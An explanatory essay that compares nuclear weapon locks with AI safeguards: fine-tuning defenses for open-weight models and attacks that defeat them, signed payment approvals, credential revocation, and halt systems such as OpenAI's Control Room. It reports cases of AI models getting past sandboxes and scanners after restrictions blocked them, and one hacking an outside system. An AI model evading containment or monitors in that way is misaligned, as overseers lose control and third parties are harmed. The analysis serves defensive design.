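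A leaked key would be hard to deal with because the developer can't change the lock on files that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas the military can recode a bomb. The key would also be easy to share, since it would take up only about 540 kilobytes even for a model with 200 billion weights.

### Making harmful retraining fail

Other researchers have tried locks without a key. Anyone can use the published model, but fine-tuning it for a harmful purpose is supposed to fail.

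Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, trained a model to resist harmful fine-tuning by simulating it. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on the harmful task, measured how well the copy did, and adjusted the original so that the same fine-tuning would work less well. They also trained the original on a useful task so that the adjustments wouldn't make it useless. They repeated these steps 50,000 times.

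Their model, BERT-tiny, has only about 4 million weights. The useful task was to identify people's professions from their biographies, and the blocked task was to identify their gender after the researchers made the pronouns neutral. The adversary had a small set of examples and 50 trials to find the best settings, with up to 1,000 training steps in each trial. It did about as well at identifying gender as if it had started from an untrained model. The model remained good at identifying professions, but the researchers left open whether users could still adapt it to unrelated tasks.

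In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied a similar method, called TAR, to a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They first suppressed the model's knowledge of weapons-related subjects, then trained it against simulated attacks. They tested it against up to 26 adversaries who could change the weights, usually for 500 steps. The table gives scores on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%.

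| Restricted subject | Original model | With TAR | With TAR, after attack | Other subjects, original model | Other subjects, with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The scores after attack are averages, and TAR resisted some adversaries less well than others. It still did better than the best earlier method, under which the biosecurity score returned to 61%.

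TAR lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. This loss affects every user all the time, and no code can reverse it. A PAL may sometimes deny its owner a weapon, but an unlocked warhead works as well as one that never had a lock.

TAR was much less successful at making a model keep refusing harmful requests. After attack, 64% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 73% for a model with ordinary safety training.

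### Making retraining ruin the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) goes further with a method called SEAM. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in the direction that most improves its match to the training examples. SEAM sets the weights so that adjustments that make the model better at giving harmful answers also make it worse at giving ordinary ones. Someone who trains the model hard enough to make it harmful should therefore also make it incompetent.

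The SEAM experiments used models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights. In the main test, the adversary had full access to the weights and trained the model on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. Gentle training left the model mostly harmless. The most aggressive training cut its average score on general tests from about 51% to below 30%, close to random guessing on some of them. Before any attack, SEAM had lowered the model's score on the same tests by less than one point.

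Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) later found, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, that SEAM and, to a lesser degree, TAR resisted attacks poorly. They also found that both generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, one of the stronger defenses from that year. PATCHER runs one long finetuning attack on the model, records how much the attack changed each weight, and trains the model to stay safe when those changes are added. It reuses the recorded changes for many training updates before running a new attack, because running a long attack before every update would take too much computation.

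The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion weights and let the adversary change all of them. Afterward, the model with PATCHER gave harmful answers to between 16% and 71% of requests, depending on the attacker's data and the test questions, compared with 25% to 76% for ordinary safety training and 72% to 97% for TAR. PATCHER had a lower rate than both for every combination of data and questions, and its developers report that the model remained useful and easy to adapt. But a worst-case failure rate of 71% is far from what the military expects of a PAL.

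Defenses tend to look better in their developers' tests than in other people's. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defenses last only several hundred training steps when others test them. The gap is smaller than it looks because one step can use several examples; at eight examples a step, 500 steps would use 4,000 examples. *TamperBench* (2026) should make such comparisons easier, since it tests 21 models against the same nine kinds of tampering.

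### Leaving the dangerous material out

Developers can try to avoid the need for a lock by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous ability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presented this as a way to make open-weight models resist tampering as well.

Researchers disagree about the second benefit. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the apparent resistance came from the model's particular weights, since different weights can produce the same behavior. The paper reports cheaply reproducing this resistance in a model trained on unfiltered data. If the paper is right, filtering still keeps facts out of the published model but may do little to slow someone who wants to teach it those facts.

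In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and repeatedly trained the model to be worse at it during the original training. To match an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-weight model then needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone. This result also measures how quickly a model relearns, so the same objection may apply.

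The largest practical example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts it in the 3-trillion-weight class. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

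The ability is therefore reduced but not absent. One likely reason is that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and removing material from the later training wouldn't remove what the model had already learned. General programming skill probably also helps with hacking, and Moonshot could hardly remove that skill without making the model much less useful.

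Filtering also weakens the model for every user. A hospital's security team that wants to test its own network gets the same model as a criminal, and no unlock code can restore the missing ability. The team would have to do its own training to add the ability or find another model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that trains general knowledge into the core of the model and each restricted subject into a separate module. As a compromise, the developer could publish the core alone and give the modules only to approved users, much as the capsules of early US bombs were kept separate from the bombs. But a module is a file, so one dishonest user could publish it.

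### Why a copied file cannot count tries

A try limit needs a record of failures that the person guessing can't reset. A PAL keeps that record inside the weapon. A model's weights don't change when it runs, so they hold no such record. A developer could supply a program that counts wrong passwords, but someone who stole the weights could run them with a different program, or go back to an unused copy whenever the count got too high. If a six-digit code in the prompt unlocked the model, a thief testing 100 codes a second could try all one million in less than three hours.

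Developers can count failed attempts if they keep the weights on their own servers. *Locket* (2025), a design for selling access to extra chatbot features, assumes this arrangement. If developers publish the weights, the key must instead be too long to guess. The list of swaps that El Feghali and colleagues use is long enough, but there may be a shortcut to finding it. Cryptographers have spent decades looking for such shortcuts in standard file encryption.

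Copying also undermines self-destruction, because retraining ruins only the copy that the attacker is working on. A thief with ten stolen bombs gets only ten attempts, but an attacker who can copy the model can keep trying. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt costs $50 in computing and independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful model that still works. After 300 attempts, the attacker would have spent $15,000 and would have about a 95% chance of having succeeded.

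Active protection is therefore a poor comparison for SEAM, which also has no sensor to detect tampering. SEAM is more like a weaklink, the part that fails in a fire or crash, because the model fails under certain conditions that a careful attacker can try to avoid. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) calls locking a model fundamentally difficult, partly because attackers can inspect the weights and undo some kinds of protection.

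A more realistic aim is to increase the resources an attack requires. Henderson and colleagues wanted harmful use to require so many that an adversary would rather train a new model from scratch. Strengthening the lock further adds nothing, because the adversary would already choose to do that.

Copies do protect legitimate users from accidents. If fine-tuning ruins their model, they lose that training but can start again from the original file. The evidence so far suggests that SEAM would rarely cause such accidents. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a protected model on 2,000 sensitive but harmless questions, and its general score didn't fall. Nor did it fall in a milder test in which a fifth of the training examples were harmful.

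However, the same researchers found that SEAM worked against kinds of harmful material they had left out when they built it. This helps against attackers but makes it hard to predict which training will set off the damage. A poison control center that trained the model on questions about toxic chemicals might ruin every copy it tried to adapt. Technicians who service a nuclear weapon reportedly have a code that switches off its tamper protection, but SEAM gives the center no equivalent.

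## Coded approval and halting of AI actions

A lock trained into a model fails once someone finds a way around it on their own copy. A lock on actions is built into the bank, database or machine that the AI is trying to use. If a hospital's bank pays only when finance officers have signed the request, it will refuse an unsigned request from a stolen copy of the hospital's AI, just as it would from the original. But this protects only the systems that require a signature. A thief could still use the stolen model to write malicious software or to attack a company that doesn't require one.

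### Approving one payment

Suppose a hospital's AI handles purchasing, and two of three finance officers, A, B and C, must approve any payment above €10,000. The process could work like this:

1. The AI writes a request with exact terms: pay €48,200 into a named supplier's account for invoice 7731, by 5 pm today. The request has a number that no other request shares.
2. A separate program, with no language model in it, shows those terms to the officers.
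3. Each officer who agrees signs the request with a private key that never leaves that officer's own device.
4. The AI sends the request and the signatures to a checker, a program on a machine that the AI can't alter.
5. The checker verifies the signatures, the signers' right to approve this kind of action, the deadline, and whether anyone has used the number before.
6. If everything passes, the checker records the number as used and instructs the bank. Only the checker has the bank's login details.

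| What reaches the checker | What it does |
|---|---|
| The request, signed by A and C, at 3 pm | Pays |
| The same signatures with the amount changed to €84,200 | Refuses, because the signatures don't match the terms |
| The request with A's signature twice | Refuses, because only one officer has approved |
| The paid request again at 4 pm | Refuses, because its number is used |
| Another request, signed by A and C, an hour after its deadline | Refuses, because the approval has expired |
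| An order to change a drug dose, signed by A and C | Refuses, because finance officers can approve only payments |

A PAL code gives much broader permission than the signatures here. It unlocks the weapon without limiting what the crew does next, whereas each signature covers one payment on fixed terms. The officers also never assemble a shared secret, which secret sharing would require. Someone who copies their signatures can only resubmit a payment that the checker has already recorded.

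The checker has to record the number before it pays. If it paid first and crashed before recording the number, it could pay the same invoice twice. If it crashes after recording but before paying, the invoice stays unpaid until someone notices and the officers sign a new request, but that is usually easier to fix than a double payment.

Requiring two officers to approve helps most when the officers' mistakes are independent. If each officer independently approves 5% of bad requests, at least two of the three will approve about 0.7% of them. The true figure would be higher, because a forged invoice that fools one officer will probably fool the others. The display could also lead the officers to make the same mistake. If the AI wrote the summary they read, it could leave out the detail that would have made them refuse.

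Approval also takes time. If the AI made 400 payments a day and two officers each spent a minute on every one, approving them would take more than 13 hours a day between the two officers. Most small payments therefore need approval in advance, within limits.

### Approval in advance

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for AI agents that shop on a person's behalf. Its official page, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, describes signed records called mandates. An open mandate sets limits, such as a budget and the cards the agent may use, while a closed mandate authorizes one particular purchase.

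Since version 0.2, released in April 2026, an agent can buy things while its user is away. The user first signs open mandates that name the agent's public key. When the agent has filled a cart, the merchant signs the exact contents and price. The agent then signs closed mandates that include a fingerprint of the merchant's signed document. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), the merchant and the payment companies have to check the signatures, the user's limits, the match with the cart, the expiry time and whether anyone has already used the mandate.

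Aviv and colleagues found no public AP2 deployment to test, so they built their own. They identified 48 threats, rated eight as high risk and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They assumed that nobody could forge a signature, but an attacker often doesn't need to, because they can mislead the agent before anyone signs. If a false product listing leads an agent to buy the wrong printer within its budget, the purchase will pass every check.

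Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, writes that Google has contributed AP2 to the industry group, which develops login standards. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a user approved. A common standard would make such approvals easier to check, but it wouldn't stop someone from misleading the agent.

A mandate's limits also protect the user only if the system that moves the money enforces them. A card issuer can check the merchant, amount and expiry before it pays. On a public blockchain, the program that controls a digital currency checks only what the user's wallet has signed. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the mandate and what the program enforces the "authority gap". It tests 12 ways of authorizing a payment against nine kinds of violation, using local copies of deployed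 code.

The table shows three of the methods. An allowance lets someone else draw money from a wallet. Coinbase designed x402 to let agents pay for things on the web. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol holds a payment until the right company collects it.

| Limit in the mandate | Unlimited allowance | Standard x402 signature | Commerce Payments Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the money | Not enforced | Enforced | Enforced |
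| Total amount | Not enforced | Enforced | Enforced |
| Expiry | Not enforced | Enforced | Enforced |
| Who may submit the payment | Enforced | Not enforced | Enforced |
| Which order it pays for | Not enforced | Not enforced | Enforced |

All 31,800 trials came out as the researchers had predicted. They also examined 26,653 authorizations that people or agents had used on Coinbase's network, and found that anyone who held the signature could have submitted 98.7% of them. A standard x402 payment still goes to the named recipient in the named amount, which limits the risk, but a merchant with two $20 orders can't tell from the blockchain which one the customer has paid for. The Commerce Payments Protocol blocked all nine violations in the tests but accounted for only 0.5% of the sample.

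The Commerce Payments Protocol closes the gap, but the wallet's signing request names an intermediate program instead of the merchant, so the user needs other trustworthy software to show who will get the money. Mandatelock, the researchers' own design, has the same drawback. It rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests and cost 25% more in network fees than a simpler transfer.

Agents inside a company more often use delegated credentials, digital passes that let an agent act for a particular person within set limits. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to apply existing standards to these agents. The candidate standards include OAuth, which issues passes with limited permissions; SPIFFE, which gives running programs a cryptographic identity; and SCIM, which could help a company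 create and remove agents' identities across many systems.

The February 2026 draft proposal contains open questions and no test results. Booth and colleagues ask how to revoke an agent's keys, tie an approval to a named human, and limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk on the project's next steps.

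### Separate keys and exercise signatures

A PAL with several codes can belong to several groups of weapons. The equivalent for AI is a separate list of approved signers for each class of action. In the hospital, finance officers could approve payments, doctors could approve changes to drug doses, and technicians could approve software updates. Someone who stole two finance officers' keys could steal money but not change a dose. The checker stores only public keys, so reading its memory wouldn't help a thief sign anything.

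If the classes depend on size, the checker also needs a running total. An agent that may spend up to €10,000 without approval could otherwise pay the €48,200 invoice in five parts. AP2 addresses this by letting an agent reuse an open mandate only while its total spending stays within the user's limits. The check has to work even when several agents use one mandate at once, which Aviv and colleagues rate as riskier than a single agent reusing it.

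Some PALs reportedly accept training codes, which let a crew practice without arming the weapon. The equivalent for AI is a signature that only a test system accepts. The simplest way to do this is to give the officers separate keys for exercises and leave the public keys for those exercises out of the live checker. You et al. tested a comparable separation between blockchains, where a wallet's signature is valid only on the network it names. None of their 3,000 attempts to use a payment authorization on the wrong network succeeded.

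Exercise signatures would protect the hospital's own systems, but not those of outsiders, if someone connected a test to them by mistake. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its unreleased models had hacked another organization's system after a testing company's misconfiguration gave the model internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). A signature scheme at Meta could not have made that system block the model.

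### A cap on refused requests

Limited-try lockout carries over least directly, because a cap on an AI's refused requests is meant to catch faults and protect the people who approve actions, not to prevent guessing. If an officer has a 1% chance of mistakenly approving a bad request each time they see it, the chance of at least one mistaken approval is about 40% if the AI asks 50 times, but about 3% if it can ask only three times.

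A cap on tries that works for people may be far too tight for software. An agent that retries twice a second would use up five tries in two seconds, perhaps because an officer's signature had expired. The checker could make the agent wait one second after the first refusal and double the wait after each further refusal. Ten waits would then take about 17 minutes, long enough for someone to notice. The checker could also ignore exact repeats when counting tries, as Apple does with wrong passcodes.

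Exact repeats usually mean a program is stuck, but a series of different requests for the same thing may mean the agent is looking for a way around the refusal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that often kept trying when restrictions blocked it, where earlier models would have stopped. It had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the benchmark called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for code. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub.

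The same model later got a credential past a scanner that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the whole sequence, so it added a monitor that reviews the entire session. A cap on refusals could have raised an alarm in either case if it counted different attempts at the same goal together. But grouping attempts this way requires judging what the agent is trying to do, which a simple counter can't do.

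An attacker can also trigger the cap on purpose. Hidden instructions in a supplier's invoice might make the hospital's AI send requests that are bound to be refused until the checker stops accepting any. Aviv and colleagues list blocking an authorized payment as one of an attacker's six goals, although their examples involve misdirected messages and stalled tools. The cap should therefore suspend only one agent's right to request one class of action, and staff should be able to pay urgent invoices by hand. A separate limit across all agents would catch an attacker who spread the requests among many agents.

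### Revoking credentials and halting the model

The nearest equivalents of command disablement are revoking an agent's credentials and halting the model. Halting works only on computers the owner controls, while revocation works against any copy that uses the revoked credentials, including a stolen one. The owner may need both, because an agent may have started other programs that keep running with its credentials after the model stops.

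Neither can undo what the agent has already done. In all 12 payment methods that You and colleagues studied, revocation worked only if it took effect before the payment went through. Revocation can also be slow. If a pass lasts an hour and other systems check only its expiry time, the agent may keep using it for up to an hour after the owner revokes it. Checking with a central service before every action removes the delay but makes every action depend on that service.

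OpenAI has built a halt system of the second kind for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, gives 35 seconds as the longest time between a decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. Monitoring models review the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job.
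2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that the software uses instead of checking with Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software blocks all requests until Control Room is working again. By November 10, the system covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs but not its public services, which have their own shutdown procedures.

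The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, and there is no outside measurement to compare it with. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported in September that the company had paused training after a research model got out of a restricted environment and an earlier mechanism meant to halt it didn't work. Regular drills on live systems would be better evidence than a design description, because a halt system that nobody has used for months may have stopped working without anyone noticing.

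The time it takes to notice a problem can matter more than the time it takes to stop it. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described rules under which OpenAI would halt a flagged process unless staff confirmed a false alarm within 30 minutes. An agent that takes two actions a second could take 3,600 in that time. Halting by default is still safer than waiting for a busy employee to respond.

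A delay does less harm if the model can't reach anything important. In November OpenAI reported that it trains models without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects the model online, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

### A halted weapon and a halted hospital

Disabling a stored warhead for eight hours harms nobody unless someone needs it then, in which case the harm could be enormous, whereas halting an AI that people depend on causes harm almost immediately.

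Suppose a hospital receives 50 medication orders an hour. Its AI can process 80 an hour, but staff can process only 20 by hand. After an eight-hour halt, 240 orders are waiting. When the AI returns, it can clear only 30 of them an hour on top of the new ones, so patients face delays for another eight hours. The backlog will be larger if the hospital has dismissed the staff who used to do this work, or if they have forgotten how.

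AI services already halt by accident. OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting logins, sign-ups, and ChatGPT features* (2026) recorded an outage on November 11, 2026 that affected logins, along with a rise in errors for businesses that connect software to OpenAI's models. The first notices gave no cause and did not identify the affected customers. A hospital whose only AI ran on that service could have lost access to it without anyone ordering a halt.

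Control Room's rule of refusing everything during a breakdown suits a laboratory better than a hospital. A control service that works 99.9% of the time is still down for about nine hours a year, which in a laboratory means idle chips. A hospital would do better to lose only the AI's power to act. The AI could keep reading records and drafting orders while staff approved each order by hand, which is slower but much safer than losing the AI entirely.

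Whoever orders a halt should also choose the narrowest one that deals with the danger. If the hospital's AI starts paying false invoices, suspending its payment credentials stops the loss without interrupting medication orders. Halting the whole model makes sense if nobody knows what else it might do.

### Who may halt and who may restore

The argument for letting one person halt an AI agent is speed. If a faulty agent loses $10,000 a minute, a duty officer who stops it in one minute saves $190,000 compared with a committee that takes 20 minutes. The same argument applies to letting guards at a nuclear site disable a weapon without waiting for headquarters.

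But anyone who can disable an AI on their own can also threaten to do so. Suppose a ministry uses an AI to pay pensions, would lose $2 million a day without it, and needs 60 days to replace it. The holder of the only disable key could demand up to about $120 million, because paying would cost the ministry less than refusing. They might also demand a favorable decision instead of money. If the ministry kept a backup system it could start within five days, the same threat would be worth at most $10 million. The Polish railway had no such backup when its trains stopped.

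The threat also depends on who can restore the service. If the ministry can cancel a halt, the holder of the key has little leverage. But the ministry could then restart a dangerous model, perhaps because the official in charge doubts the alarm and wants the pensions paid on time. Deciding who can restore the service therefore needs as much care as deciding who can halt it.

Requiring a quorum to halt an AI makes coercion harder, since one person can no longer carry out a threat to halt it. It also makes a halt slower, and an attacker could prevent one by keeping enough members out of contact. Requiring a quorum for approvals makes coercion easier, because people can deny a service by refusing to sign. If k of n people must approve an action, any n − k + 1 of them can block it. For example, if two of three finance officers must sign a payment, it takes two to block it, but if all three must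 sign, any one of them can block it.

In a mixed design, one person can stop the AI briefly, but keeping it stopped requires several people. For the hospital, five people might hold separate halt keys: two from the hospital, two from the company that supplies the AI, and one from a regulator.

| Order | Who can give it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pause some or all of the AI's actions | Any one of the five | 30 minutes |
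| Extend the pause | Any three of the five | Seven days, then they must decide again |
| Restore the AI early | Any three, including someone from the hospital and someone who did not order the pause | Until the next pause |

These keys should approve only halts and restorations, so that someone who stole one could interrupt the service but not move money or change a dose. Each person should be able to order only one pause a day. Otherwise, one person could disable the AI indefinitely by ordering a new pause every half hour.

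If each of the five mistakenly pauses the AI once a year, the hospital loses two and a half hours of service. If one person could instead disable it until the others restored it, and restoring it took three days, the same five mistakes would lose the hospital 15 days of service.

This arrangement is weakest in a real emergency when the others don't answer. If each of the five has an 80% chance of being reachable within half an hour, there is about a 6% chance that fewer than three will be, and the pause will end before they can extend it. What happens when the pause ends should depend on the danger. A research model that may have escaped should stay off until someone restores it. A hospital's AI could come back in the limited form in which staff approve each action, so that a single absent or hostile official can't keep it from patients.

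OpenAI already uses a simple graded halt for the model that kept trying to get past its restrictions. A monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether to resume. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often. One weakness is that the user who decides whether an alarm was false also wants the task finished.

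The power to halt a model is also a legal matter when a hospital or ministry depends on it. In August 2026, members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Rep. Lieu's office. A law that only required AI companies to have a halt mechanism would leave those companies with leverage over the ministry. The law would also need to specify who may order a halt, how long it may last, and how the institution losing the service can challenge the order before harm is done.
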